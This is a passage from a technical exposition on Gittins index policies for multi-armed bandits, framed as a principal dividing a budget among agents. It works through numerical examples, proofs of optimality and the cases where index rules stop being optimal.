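Once an agent succeeds, he gets the whole budget from then on. If a succeeds after 0.2 units of work, his running minimum stays at 0.67, so σ_a(W) is infinite at every lower level. The level N(t) then never falls to 0.60, so b never works. With the earlier draws S_a = 0.5 and S_b = 0.1, a has no success in his grace period, the principal begins to split the budget, and b succeeds at time 0.55. By then a has done 0.45 units of work. He never works again, although he is good and would have succeeded after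 another 0.05 units.

If neither agent succeeds and there is no outside option, the equal split continues forever. With the outside option of 1/10 in Bardhi and colleagues' illustration, the principal would abandon both agents at τ(0.1) = 2.95, after 1.65 units of work by a and 1.30 by b.

Bardhi and colleagues also give the grace period for agents who produce both kinds of signal, successes at rate λ_h if they are good and failures at a lower rate λ_ℓ if they are bad. The formula is the same, except that λ_h − λ_ℓ replaces λ. With λ_h = 2 and λ_ℓ = 1, the grace period in the example doubles to 0.69, although a failure by agent a would now end it early. As the two rates approach each other, the grace period grows without limit, and the principal treats the agents almost like breakdown arms.

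The construction works the same way for more than two agents. Suppose a third agent with a belief of 1/5 joins the example. His starting index is 0.43, and the level falls to this index at time 1.04 if nobody has succeeded. From then on, each agent gets a third of the budget.

The index rule also covers agents of different kinds. Suppose a is a breakthrough arm and b is a breakdown arm, with the same beliefs as before. Agent a again works alone for 0.347 units of time. If he has no success by then, b takes over the whole budget instead of half, because each moment without a failure raises b's index above 0.60. Agent a receives budget again only if b fails.

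When successes are inconclusive, an agent who succeeds during the phase of equal sharing temporarily gets the whole budget. He keeps it until his index falls back to its level just before the success, which takes at least 0.69 units of time with the success rates of 2 and 1 used earlier. Sharing then resumes.

### Unequal shares

Equal shares depend on the agents having the same v and λ. To find the shares in general, suppose that two breakthrough arms are at the same level, and let d_i be the speed at which agent i's index falls per unit of operating time. Since he has share k_i of the budget, his index falls at speed k_i d_i in calendar time. The two indices stay equal only if

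k_a d_a = k_b d_b.

Together with k_a + k_b = 1, this gives k_a = d_b/(d_a + d_b). For any number of agents at the same level,

k_i = (1/d_i) / Σ_j (1/d_j),

so the shares are inversely proportional to the speeds. The construction leads to the same result: the derivative of T_i(t) = σ_i(N(t)) is σ_i′(N)N′(t), and the slope σ_i′ equals −1/d_i.

For the speeds themselves, recall that silence lowers the logarithm of the index odds G/(v − G) at rate λ. It follows that

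d_i = λ_i G(1 − G/v_i).

If the agents are worth the same when good, everything except λ_i cancels out, and their shares are inversely proportional to their signal rates. Suppose b's signal rate is 6 instead of 2. His starting index rises from 0.60 to 0.78, so he works first, although his belief is still 1/3. After 0.026 units of work without a success, his index has fallen to a's 0.75. From then on, a gets three quarters of the budget and b gets one quarter.

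The principal gives the slower agent more of her time because a moment without a success from him changes her opinion less. With these shares, the two agents would also succeed equally often if both were good, since 2 × 3/4 = 6 × 1/4 = 1.5.

The shares vary over time if the agents differ in v. Suppose both signal rates are 2, and agent a is worth 1 if good while agent b is worth 2 if good. When both indices are at 0.60, a's would fall at speed 0.48 if a had the whole budget, and b's at 0.84 if b had it. Keeping the indices equal therefore gives a 64 per cent of the budget. a's share is down to 55 per cent when both indices reach 0.30, and it approaches one half as they go to zero.

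### Sharing as rapid alternation

A physician cannot split a patient between two surgeons, so she can share referrals only by having the surgeons take turns. When the turns are very short, this leads to the shares derived above. Suppose that time is divided into periods of length δ and that the principal gives each period entirely to the agent whose index is highest at its start, choosing a if they are equal.

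When two identical breakthrough arms, a and b, are at the same level, the index rule alternates between them until one succeeds. After n periods, their operating times since the tie differ by at most δ. As δ goes to zero, each agent's operating time therefore approaches half the time since the tie.

For the unlike pair, a silent period lowers the logarithm of a's index odds by 2δ and b's by 6δ. Starting from a tie, the principal chooses a, then b, then a twice more, and the indices are equal again. Agent a has operated in three of the four periods, which matches his share of 3/4, and his operating time is always less than one period away from what that share would give him.

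Long periods can still change who goes first, because the index itself depends on δ. If the principal must commit to an agent for a whole period, the factor 1 + λ/r in the index odds becomes

(1 − e^(−(r+λ)δ)) / (1 − e^(−rδ)).

With δ = 0.1, agent a has an index of 0.731 and the faster agent b has 0.726, so a starts. With δ = 0.01, the indices are 0.748 and 0.773, so b starts, as he does in continuous time. Eplett (1986) gives conditions under which both the discrete-time indices and the best attainable payoffs converge to their continuous-time values.

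## Why the payoff of an index rule is a discounted sum of index values

The level N(t), from which the principal works out who should have the budget, also determines her expected payoff. Under an index rule,

E ∫₀^∞ r e^(−rt) Σ_i k_i(t) p_i(t) v dt = E ∫₀^∞ r e^(−rt) max_j M_j(T_j(t)) dt.

The left-hand side is the normalised payoff from the agents' work. The right-hand side is the discounted average of the highest running minimum, which is N(t) when the principal follows an index rule. This equation, called the payoff identity, also holds outside the Poisson model. Wang proves a discrete-time version for any bounded rewards, and Durandard uses a continuous-time version for a wide class of random processes. The same reasoning shows that no other division of the budget earns more than the index rule.

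The index here is a flow, whereas Durandard and Wang both measure it as a lump sum, the single payment for which the principal would give up the agent. The flow is r times the lump sum in continuous time, and 1 − β times the lump sum in Wang's model, where β is the one-period discount factor. Durandard's formula still looks the same as the one above because he does not multiply the lifetime payoff on the left-hand side by r. In the running example r is 1, so the two units give the same numbers and a mix-up would go unnoticed. With r = 1/20, an index of 0.75 as a flow would be 15 as a lump sum.

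### A single agent

With only one agent and no outside option, the principal always uses him and earns pv. The identity then implies that the discounted average of the running minimum of his index is also pv, although the index starts above pv.

With a breakdown arm, agent a's running minimum is 0.75 until he fails and 0 afterwards. He is bad with probability 1/2, so the expected discount factor at his failure, counted as zero if he never fails, is (1/2)(2/3) = 1/3. The discounted average of his running minimum is therefore 0.75 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.50. For agent b, the expected discount factor is (2/3)(2/3) = 4/9, and the average is 0.60 × (1 − 4/9) = 1/3.

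For a breakthrough arm, let p(t) be the belief after t units of work without a success, and let q(t) = 1 − p + pe^(−λt) be the probability of having had none. While the arm is silent, the running minimum equals the current index G(p(t)) and contributes rG(p(t)) per unit of time. Successes arrive at rate λp(t), and each one fixes the running minimum at G(p(t)) for ever, which is worth G(p(t)) from that moment on. The total is

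∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) q(t) [r + λp(t)] G(p(t)) dt.

The denominator of the index is r + λp(t), so the bracket cancels it and leaves vp(t)(r + λ). Since q(t)p(t) = pe^(−λt), the integral becomes

vp ∫₀^∞ (r + λ) e^(−(r+λ)t) dt = pv.

Averaging the current index would overstate the payoff. For agent a, the discounted average is 0.63 on a breakthrough arm and 0.59 on a breakdown arm, compared with a true payoff of 0.50. The starting index already includes the prospect of good news, so if the index rises when the news arrives, the average counts that prospect twice.

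### Renting the agents

Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins index for multiarmed bandits*, proved that the index rule is optimal without the usual interchange argument, which swaps two stretches of work and compares the payoffs. Durandard explains the idea by imagining that the principal has to rent the agents from an agency. The agency charges for each agent's time at the lowest value his index has reached so far, so it never raises the charge after good news.

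*No policy makes an expected profit.* An agent's work can be divided into stretches, each of which begins when his index reaches a new low. The charge is constant during a stretch and equals his index at the start. By definition, this is the highest charge at which the principal can break even, so she cannot profit from any plan for quitting during the stretch, and she breaks even if she stays until it ends. On a silent breakthrough arm, the index reaches new lows continuously, so these stretches are the limit of very short ones.

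The principal might also try to profit by interrupting an agent and returning to him later. Suppose that by the time he has worked for s units of time, she has spent D(s) units on other agents. His rewards and charges at s then carry an extra discount factor e^(−rD(s)), which never rises as he works. Her expected profit from him is therefore the same as if she had kept him until s with probability e^(−rD(s)) and otherwise quit earlier. Since no quitting plan makes a profit, interruptions cannot make one either.

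Under an index rule, the principal switches agents only when the current agent's index is at its lowest value so far. She therefore completes every stretch she begins, and her expected payoff equals the expected charges she pays.

*An index rule pays the most in charges.* Fix a level w. Agent i's charge stays above w only until operating time σ_i(w), so the agents together can supply at most τ(w) = Σ_i σ_i(w) units of work at charges above w. The discounted time spent on this work is greatest when it all comes first, in which case it equals 1 − e^(−rτ(w)). An index rule puts it first for every w at once. A charge of 0.75 exceeds every w between 0 and 0.75, so integrating over w gives the total charges,

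∫₀^∞ (1 − e^(−rτ(w))) dw.

This holds on every path separately, so it requires no averaging and no assumption about how the agents are related.

Any policy's payoff is therefore at most the charges under that policy. These are at most the charges under an index rule, which equal the index rule's payoff. Under an index rule, the working agent always has the highest running minimum, so the charges also equal the right-hand side of the identity.

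Charges are running minima, so they never rise over time. Wang also concludes from this that if the principal received the charges as her rewards, she could take the highest one available at each moment without considering the future. Replacing the true rewards with the charges therefore removes the conflict between earning and learning but keeps the best attainable payoff the same.

The table compares four policies for the two breakdown arms in the example. The last column shows the discounted average of the highest running minimum under each policy.

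| Division of the budget | Payoff | Charges paid | Highest running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a until he fails, then b (index rule) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| b until he fails, then a | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.639 |
| Equal split until one fails, then the other | 0.542 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| a for ever | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

The three columns agree only for the index rule. Durandard's claim that the principal would make a loss against these charges with any other strategy is slightly too strong. If she starts with b and keeps him until he fails, she still breaks even, and her payoff is lower only because she pays the high charges later. With an equal split, she loses 0.040 because she gives half the budget to each agent while both have indices above their running minima.

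The last column never falls below 0.611, because no policy lowers the highest running minimum faster than an index rule. The optimal payoff is therefore the largest possible value in the payoff column and the smallest possible value in the last column. For a policy that is not an index rule, the right-hand side of the identity exceeds both the policy's own payoff and the payoff of the index rule.

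*On Gittins' index theorem in continuous time* (Bank and Küchler, 2007) identifies all the optimal policies. A policy is optimal if it follows the agent with the highest current index and if, whenever an agent does not have the whole budget, his index is at its lowest value so far. The equal split in the table does not meet the second condition.

### Varying the outside option

In Peter Whittle's approach, the principal has an outside option W, and we study how her best payoff changes as W improves. Wang explains that adding this option lets the principal treat each agent as a separate stopping problem.

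Start again with one agent, and let V(W) be the principal's best normalised payoff when she can leave for a flow of W. If W rises by a small amount δ, she can keep her old plan and gain δ times the expected discount factor at the time she leaves. If W falls by δ, the same plan costs her the same amount. In either case a new plan may do better, so the slope of V just above W is at least this discount factor and the slope just below W is at most this factor. V is convex, because it is the maximum of many plans whose payoffs are linear in W. The two slopes therefore agree at almost every W, and

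V′(W) = E e^(−rσ(W)),

where σ(W) is the time at which the running minimum reaches W.

When agent a is a breakdown arm, V(W) = 1/2 + W/3 for W below 0.75. The slope, 1/3, is the expected discount factor at the time he fails. When W is above 0.75, the principal leaves at once, so V(W) = W and the slope is 1.

Integrating the slope downwards from a level so high that she leaves at once gives

V(W) = W + ∫_W^∞ (1 − E e^(−rσ(w))) dw.

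The agent is still at work at time t with outside option w exactly when his running minimum is above w. The term 1 − e^(−rσ(w)) is therefore the discounted time for which the running minimum exceeds w. Durandard substitutes this into the integral and changes the order of integration, which gives

V(W) = E ∫₀^∞ r e^(−rt) max{M(t), W} dt.

When W = 0, this is the payoff identity for one agent. When W = 1/2, it gives 2/3 if a is a breakdown arm and 0.60 if a is a breakthrough arm, the same payoffs as before.

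With several agents, the principal also has to decide when to leave the whole group. Let Φ(W) be her best payoff with all the agents, V_i(W) her best payoff with agent i alone, and Φ₋ᵢ(W) her best payoff without him. Durandard uses the inequalities

max{Φ₋ᵢ(W), V_i(W)} ≤ Φ(W) ≤ Φ₋ᵢ(W) + V_i(W) − W.

The lower bound holds because the principal can always ignore some of the agents. The upper bound holds because agent i cannot add more to the group than he would add to the outside option alone. When his index falls to W, V_i(W) equals W and both bounds become Φ₋ᵢ(W), so the principal can drop him without lowering her payoff. She therefore never needs more than σ_i(W) units of work from him, and she can leave the group by time τ(W).

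Leaving earlier raises the expected discount factor, so the slope of Φ is at least E e^(−rτ(W)). Integrating as before gives an upper bound on what any policy can earn without an outside option:

Φ(0) ≤ ∫₀^∞ (1 − E e^(−rτ(W))) dW.

The rental argument shows that an index rule reaches this bound, because the right-hand side is the expected total charge under that rule. Durandard's inequalities alone do not show that any policy reaches it.

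Since τ(W) is the sum of the agents' separate quitting times, e^(−rτ(W)) is the product of their discount factors. If the agents are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. Writing D_i(W) = E e^(−rσ_i(W)), the payoff of an index rule is

Φ(0) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π_i D_i(W)] dW.

Each D_i can be worked out from agent i alone, even though the principal's decisions about him depend on all the others.

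Weber also proved that the best payoff is submodular in the set of projects, which means that an extra project adds less to the payoff when more projects are already available. This follows from the formula, because a new agent's discount factor multiplies a product that each agent already in the group makes smaller.

### The two totals in the example

For the breakdown arms the factors are D_a = 1/3 below 0.75 and D_b = 4/9 below 0.60, and each is 1 at higher levels. The product is therefore 4/27 below 0.60 and 1/3 between 0.60 and 0.75. The integral comes to

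0.60 × 23/27 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.611.

The identity gives the same number through the path of N(t), which is 0.75 until a fails, 0.60 until b fails and zero after that:

0.75 × (1 − 1/3) + 0.60 × (1/3)(1 − 4/9) = 0.611.

The direct calculation is even shorter. Agent a contributes his expected value of 1/2. When he fails, the principal switches to b, who is worth 1/3 from then on, so the total is 1/2 + (1/3)(1/3) = 11/18, or about 0.611.

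On breakthrough arms, the principal gives up agent i at operating time σ_i(W) only if he has had no success by then, so at levels below his starting index

D_i(W) = e^(−rσ_i) [1 − p_i + p_i e^(−λσ_i)],

where p_i is his starting belief. The table compares the resulting factors with those for breakdown arms.

| Outside option W | D_a, breakthrough | D_b, breakthrough | Product, breakthrough | Product, breakdown |
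|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A low product means that the principal is likely to keep an agent for a long time at that outside option. Breakthrough arms have the lower product when the outside option is poor, because she then waits a long time for a success. When the outside option is good, she soon drops a breakthrough arm that has had no success, but she keeps a breakdown arm that has had no breakdown. Integrating over all levels of the outside option gives a payoff of 0.559 for the breakthrough arms.

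To check this directly, treat a success as winning a permanent payoff of 1. During a's grace period of 0.347, the principal's expected payoff, including the value of any success, is

∫₀^0.347 (3/2) e^(−3t) dt = 0.323.

With probability 3/4 there is no success by then, and both agents have a belief of 1/3. From that point the equal split is worth

(1/3) ∫₀^∞ (2e^(−2s) + e^(−3s)) ds = 4/9.

The discount factor at the end of the grace period is 0.707, so the total is 0.323 + 0.75 × 0.707 × 4/9 = 0.559 (exactly 1/2 + √2/24). The level N(t) gives the same total because the cancellation for a single breakthrough arm also holds at every instant of the grace period and the equal split.

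Always using a gives a payoff of 0.500, and full information gives 0.667. The index rule closes two thirds of this gap with breakdown arms and about 35 per cent with breakthrough arms.

With breakdown arms, the shortfall of 0.056 comes entirely from the case in which a is bad and b is good. The principal earns nothing until a fails, and then b works forever. With breakthrough arms, the shortfall is 0.108. The case in which only b is good accounts for 0.078 of it, because b has to wait out a's grace period and then share the budget with the bad agent until b succeeds. The other 0.029 comes from the case in which only a is good, because if a does not succeed during his grace period, the principal starts giving half her budget to b.

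An outside option of 1/10, as in Bardhi and colleagues' illustration, replaces N(t) with 1/10 whenever N(t) is lower. The payoff rises to 0.626 for the breakdown arms but only to 0.560 for the breakthrough arms. If neither breakthrough arm produces a breakthrough, the principal takes the outside option only at time 2.95, when discounting has already removed most of its value.

### Keeping an account for each agent

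El Karoui and Karatzas use martingales, random processes whose expected future value always equals their present value. Durandard reproduces the argument in a lemma that he needs for workers who want promotion. In normalised units, the account for agent i after s units of work is

U_i(s) = e^(−rs) [V_i(s; M_i(s)) − M_i(s)] + ∫₀^s r e^(−ru) [p_i(u)v − M_i(u)] du.

Here V_i(s; W) is the principal's best payoff from continuing with agent i alone when she can leave for W. The integral is her profit so far if she pays the running minimum as a charge. The bracket in front is her surplus, the value of being able to continue at today's charge. It is zero at the start and whenever the index is at a new low, and positive otherwise.

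The account is a martingale, so on average a gain in surplus offsets any loss so far. When agent a starts as a breakthrough arm, the principal pays a charge of 0.75 for an expected payoff of 0.50, a loss of 0.25 per unit of time. But successes arrive at an expected rate of λp = 1, and each one lets her keep a good agent forever at a charge of 0.75, which gives her a surplus of 0.25.

On a breakdown arm, the surplus builds up while the agent works without failing. If agent a has worked for 0.347 units of time without failing, the belief is 2/3 and the right to continue at a charge of 0.75 is worth 0.083. By then the principal has paid 0.220 in charges for an expected payoff of 0.170, so she is down by 0.050. The surplus is worth 0.059 when discounted to the start, so she is ahead by 0.009 if he is still working. On average, her losses if he fails earlier cancel this gain.

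When the principal divides her time, the extra discount factor for agent i at calendar time t is e^(−r(t − T_i(t))). Weighting each change in his account by this factor leaves the expected total at zero. The total has two parts:

E ∫₀^∞ r e^(−rt) [p_i(T_i(t))v − M_i(T_i(t))] dT_i(t) + E ∫₀^∞ e^(−r(t − T_i(t))) dX_i(t) = 0,

where p_i(T_i(t)) is the belief at operating time T_i(t) and X_i(t) is the discounted surplus e^(−rT_i(t)) [V_i − M_i] at the same operating time.

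Under an index rule, the principal never interrupts an agent while his index is above its running minimum, so the weight is constant during each such period. The surplus is zero when the period begins and when it ends. If the period never ends, the discounted surplus tends to zero. The second part is therefore zero, and the expected payoff from each agent equals the expected charges for him. Summing over the agents gives the payoff identity.

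For any other policy, the second part is zero or more, because the surplus is never negative and the weight can only fall. The payoff from each agent is therefore at most the charges for him, as in the rental argument. The difference between the two is the loss from interruptions, which occurs because the principal postpones surplus.

The equality holds for each agent separately, so the total can be split by agent. With breakdown arms, a contributes 0.500 and b contributes 0.111. With breakthrough arms, a contributes 0.441 and b contributes 0.118, because b takes over some of the time in which a would have earned something.

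### Where independence matters

All three arguments assume that the principal learns nothing about the other agents by observing one of them. In the rental argument, the time she spends elsewhere can act as a random quitting plan for agent i only if it carries no information about his future. In the martingale argument, his account must remain a martingale when she can also see his colleagues' results. Whittle's argument uses independence to establish the upper bound and to write the expected discount factor as a product. The step concerning the order in which the principal pays the charges is the only one that does not require independence.

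Unlike in the running example, suppose that two agents, a and b, are breakdown arms and that exactly one of them is good, each with probability 1/2. Each agent's index, computed from his own record alone, is 0.75. The principal rents a until he fails and then rents b, who is now certain to be good but still costs 0.75. Her payoff is 1/2 + (1/2)(2/3) = 0.833, while she pays a charge of 0.75 forever. Her payoff exceeds the supposed upper bound, and she makes a profit that would be impossible if the agents were independent.

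The agents need not be fully independent. El Karoui and Karatzas later showed that an index rule can still be optimal in continuous time if the agents are independent conditional on the history they share. For example, two surgeons may have trained at the same hospital, as long as the physician already knows how good the training was and would learn nothing more about one surgeon from the other's results. Wang proved that, under this weaker condition in discrete time, every rule that follows the highest current index is optimal and the formulas for the optimal payoff remain equivalent. He says it is unknown whether the formulas are also equivalent in continuous time under the same condition.

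## When index rules stop being optimal

The proof that an index rule is optimal assumes that working with other agents first only delays what agent a would earn for the principal. An index rule can be suboptimal if waiting has any other effect, or if the best way to use agent a depends on which other agents are available.

### Arms that carry news about each other

In the earlier case of two breakdown arms, exactly one of which is good, each index is 0.75, but the principal earns 0.833 by working with a until he fails and then switching to b. If she also had an outside option of 0.8, comparing indices would wrongly lead her to take it, because the index of a leaves out what his failure would reveal about b.

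Separate indices can also put the agents in the wrong order. Suppose a is the good one with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, and a bad b fails at rate 5 instead of 2. The indices are 0.82 for a and 0.80 for b, so an index rule starts with a and earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.867. Starting with b earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9, because b reveals sooner which of the two is good. Recomputing the indices along the way does not help, because a's index rises and b's falls while a works without failing.

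*The Gittins Index* describes the same flaw in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the highest point of an unknown function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. An index based on current beliefs reflects what past evaluations showed about neighbouring points, but not what the next evaluation will show about them. The optimal policy for this problem is intractable. In benchmark tests by Xie and colleagues, the index rule matched or beat most of its competitors.

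### Arms that change while they wait

Return to independent breakdown arms with beliefs of 1/2 and 1/3, and suppose that agent b looks for another job whenever he is idle and leaves at rate ρ. Agent a stays in any case. If the principal starts with a, she can use b later only if b is still there when a fails, so her payoff is

1/2 + (1/2)(1/3) × λ/(λ + r + ρ) = 1/2 + 1/(3(3 + ρ)).

This is 0.611 when ρ = 0, as before, and 0.537 when ρ = 6. If she starts with b, she earns 0.556 for any ρ, so she should start with b once ρ exceeds 3. The Gittins indices are still 0.75 and 0.60, because b behaves as before while she is using it. In *Index policies for discounted bandit problems with availability constraints*, Dayanik and colleagues study arms that can become unavailable temporarily or permanently, such as jobs that a foreman cannot schedule when raw materials are missing. They note that the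 Gittins rule is not optimal in general for such arms.

Peter Whittle called arms that can change while idle "restless bandits". He proposed paying the principal a subsidy m for each unit of time she leaves an arm idle, an approach that *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews. An arm is indexable if the set of states in which she should leave it idle only grows as m rises, from no states to every state. The Whittle index of a state is then the subsidy at which using the arm and leaving it idle are equally good. For an arm that does not change while idle, it equals the Gittins index.

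Agent b is indexable, which guarantees that his Whittle index exists but not that following it is optimal. His index is still 0.60 because, at that subsidy, the principal is willing to keep him idle forever and so loses nothing if he leaves. Whittle's rule therefore also starts with a, which is the wrong choice when ρ exceeds 3.

Fryer and Harms (2017), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, found a case in which the index gives the optimal policy. A student or job seeker chooses between a safe activity and a risky one, and the return to the risky one grows with practice and declines without it. They prove that the person should do all the risky work first and then switch permanently to the safe activity, and that the index has the same formula as Gittins'. The proof requires that the safe alternative does not change, so it does not cover the example above, where b competes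 with another uncertain agent.

Some arms are not indexable. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per period and the principal has one chance to overhaul a machine, at a cost of 4. After an overhaul, the machine runs unattended forever. Without one, she loses 10 in every later period in which she doesn't attend to it. With a subsidy of m for each unattended period, the overhaul is worth −4 + 9m and skipping it is worth m. She skips it if m is 0 but carries it out if m is 1, because the overhaul lets her collect the subsidy in every later period. Raising the subsidy for idleness therefore makes work more attractive, so no single index can describe this state.

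Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that the general restless problem is PSPACE-hard, even when the arms are deterministic. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size and no limit on time. Niño-Mora quotes their view that this is much stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

### More than one unit of budget

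If the principal had two units of budget and could give both to the same agent, she would face the one-unit problem, only sped up. Index rules can fail when each agent can use only one unit at a time. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and she can work on two different projects per period. Projects X and Y each pay 10 the first time she works on them, Z pays 9 each of the first two times, and none pays anything after that. X and Y have the highest indices, so an index rule puts them first and then spends two periods on Z with half the budget unused. This earns 20 + 8.1 + 7.3 = 35.4. Working on X and Z first, and then on Y and Z, earns 19 + 17.1 = 36.1. With one unit of budget, the index order X, Y, Z, Z would be optimal.

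*A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) cites John Gittins and colleagues' textbook for the result that the theorem holds only if the principal works on one arm at a time, over an infinite horizon, with constant exponential discounting. The problem is harder still if arms use different amounts of the budget, as in Glazebrook and Minty's *A Generalized Gittins Index* (2009), because the principal must then consider what each arm uses as well as what it earns.

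With many arms the loss can become negligible. Whittle replaced the requirement that exactly M of N arms work in every period with the requirement that M work on average. The subsidy is then the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, and the principal can solve the problem one arm at a time. The relaxed problem gives an upper bound on the true payoff. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that the best average reward per arm approaches this bound as M and N grow in a fixed ratio. Whittle had conjectured that the average reward under his index rule would also approach the bound. Weber and Weiss showed that it does if the differential equation describing a very large population under the rule converges to the same equilibrium from every starting point, but that the conjecture is false in general.

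### Costs of switching

When two breakthrough arms are equal, the index rule divides the budget equally between them, which is the limit of alternating between them ever faster. Any fixed cost per switch would make this alternation infinitely expensive. The principal could switch less often, but no index can determine when she should switch.

Suppose each move to a project costs 1, including the first, and the discount factor is 1/2. Project 1 pays 10 once and then nothing. Project 2 pays 10.2 the first time and 6 every time after. Project 3, which may or may not be available, always pays 8.

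| Order of work | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 1, then 2 for good | 16.60 |
| 2, then 1, then 2 for good | 16.45 |
| 1, then 2, then 3 for good | 17.35 |
| 2, then 1, then 3 for good | 17.45 |

Without project 3, the principal will end up on project 2, so she should do project 1 first to avoid having to switch back to project 2 later. With project 3, she ends up there instead and should start with project 2 because it pays slightly more. An index would have to rank projects 1 and 2 the same way in both cases. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that no index is always optimal when switching is costly. Some of these problems fit the restless framework, since an arm's state can include whether the principal is working on it, but Glazebrook and Minty call the search for optimal policies "famously intractable".

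### Deadlines and other ways of discounting

Suppose the principal has two periods and does not discount. Project X pays nothing the first time the principal works on it and 10 the second, while project Y pays 6 once. The best average per period is 5 for X and 6 for Y, so an index rule starts with Y. That leaves too little time to finish X, so the rule earns 6 in total, whereas working on X twice earns 10. With exponential discounting and no deadline, working on Y first would only delay X's payment.

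According to Banks and Sundaram, Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt proved that the theorem requires geometric discounting, the discrete-time form of exponential discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that a deadline also makes every arm restless, because the number of periods left becomes part of each arm's state and falls whether or not the arm is in use.

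Using an index rule when it is not optimal may lose little in practice. In *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) could hardly distinguish the index rule from the optimal policy in simulations with two arms and short horizons. He also gives an example where the two differ. The index rule starts with the second arm when a parameter of that arm exceeds about 0.082, but starting with that arm is optimal only when the parameter exceeds about 0.116.

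### Arms with a choice of how to run them

So far the principal has only decided how much of the budget each arm gets. A superprocess is an arm that can be run in more than one way, and she also chooses which. For example, let agent a be a breakdown arm with a belief of 1/2. Before he starts work, she can either put him on trial as usual or offer him a permanent contract. The contract gives him the whole budget for ever, but he accepts lower pay, which is worth an extra 0.1 per unit of time to her. The contract is therefore worth 0.6. With an outside option of W, a trial is worth 1/2 + W/3 for W up to 0.75.

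The contract is better if W is below 0.3, the trial is better between 0.3 and 0.75, and above 0.75 she should do neither. The index of a is 0.75, and at that level the best way to use him is a trial, so an index rule chooses the trial. But the best way to employ a depends on the other agent. If the only other agent is a breakdown arm with a belief of 0.2, a trial followed by the other agent earns 0.567, less than the 0.6 from the contract. If the other agent is b, with a belief of 1/3, the trial earns 0.611, so it is better than the contract.

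Whittle's condition rules this out. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (2026) states it as a requirement that one way of running the arm, chosen without knowing the outside payoff, is optimal whenever leaving is not. If every arm meets the condition in every state, the principal can decide in advance how to run each one, and the index rule is optimal again. In the example, the condition holds if the contract adds nothing, because the trial is then never worse, or if the contract adds at least 0.25, because the contract is then never worse. It fails for every value in between.

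Whittle's condition is restrictive. In a well-known search problem, a buyer can pay to look inside a box or take it unopened. She should take it unopened if her alternative is poor, but look first if the alternative is better. *The Gittins Index* reports that such a box meets the condition only if looking costs so much that it is never worthwhile, and that finding the optimal policy for several boxes is NP-hard. The condition does hold in the search problem of *The Staged Pandora's Box*, where a searcher can examine a candidate further or keep the best result already obtained from it. That result has a known value, so she can compare it with the index for further examination without considering the other candidates.

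When the condition fails, the formula that gave the payoff of an index rule as an integral over outside options still gives an upper bound on the best attainable payoff, as Niño-Mora reports from work by David Brown and James Smith. In the example with the rival whose belief is 0.2, the bound is 0.62 and the best attainable payoff is 0.60.

The other tool is to fix one way of running each arm and measure the loss. In *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, Scully and Doval (2024) measure it as the factor by which rewards from the fixed way would have to rise to make up for the lost choice at every outside payoff. If the principal always puts *a* on trial, the factor is 1.2, since 1.2 × 0.5 equals the contract's 0.6. The index rule then earns at least 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the best payoff against any set of ordinary rivals.

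### Choices the principal cannot undo

The permanent contract is also an irreversible choice. In 1979 Kevin Glazebrook studied a general model of such choices, in which the principal can freeze an arm at any time and play it for ever. According to Durandard, Glazebrook found conditions under which an index rule remains optimal, but the model lets the decision to freeze an arm depend only on that arm's state. In the example, the principal could base her offer to a on a's record but not on b's.

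This restriction is awkward for an organisation that wants to compare candidates before it promotes one of them. Durandard drops it and instead develops a version of Whittle's condition for promotion contracts. The restriction cannot simply be dropped in every model. *On the Optimal Scheduling of Attention* (Eliaz, Fershtman and Frug, 2021) lists several recent models in which the optimal strategy is not an index rule. In these models, someone gathers costly information about a few options and then permanently chooses one.

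### Idle arms that still affect the payoff

The standard model also assumes that idle arms contribute nothing, but a manager's teams still produce when she is not attending to them. Index policies can still be optimal when idle arms contribute. According to *On transforming an index for generalised bandit problems* (Glazebrook and Greatrix, 1995), Peter Nash proved in 1980 that they are optimal for a class of "generalised" bandits, in which each idle arm multiplies the reward of the working arm by a factor that depends on the idle arm's state.

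Eliaz and colleagues treat both sums and products. Let task i in state x produce u_i(x) when the manager attends to it and v_i(x) when she does not, and let its state change only when she attends to it. If outputs add up, she can credit each period of attention with

u_i(x) − v_i(x) + [β/(1 − β)] × [v_i(x′) − v_i(x)],

where β is the discount factor and x′ is the task's next state. The first difference is the immediate gain from attention. The second part is the value of the change in the task's idle output, as if it lasted for ever. If she attends to the task again, the next credit corrects for this. The total payoff is then a constant plus the discounted credits, and the credits depend only on the task that has her attention, so the ordinary Gittins index applies.

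In one of their examples, a worker of skill x produces x under guidance and x² alone. A period of training moves the worker's skill to a random level among 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 that is no lower than the current one. Guidance immediately raises output by 2/9 for workers at 1/3 and at 2/3, but those at 1/3 have more room to improve, so the manager trains them first. Beginners, whose skill is 0, come next if β exceeds about 0.62. A less patient manager trains workers at 2/3 before beginners, because guiding a beginner brings no immediate gain.

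The additive model also covers some cases in which only the chosen arm produces anything. A firm that bargains with one supplier gets a better price if its other supplier is productive, so the idle supplier still adds to its payoff. Suppose that the firm has bargaining power z, and that a supplier's productivity rises by 1 with the first project and by θ times the previous increase with each later one. Eliaz and colleagues show that the firm should alternate between two identical suppliers in every period if

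β ≥ z / [1 − θ(1 − z)],

and otherwise stay with one for good. With z = θ = 1/2, the threshold is 2/3.

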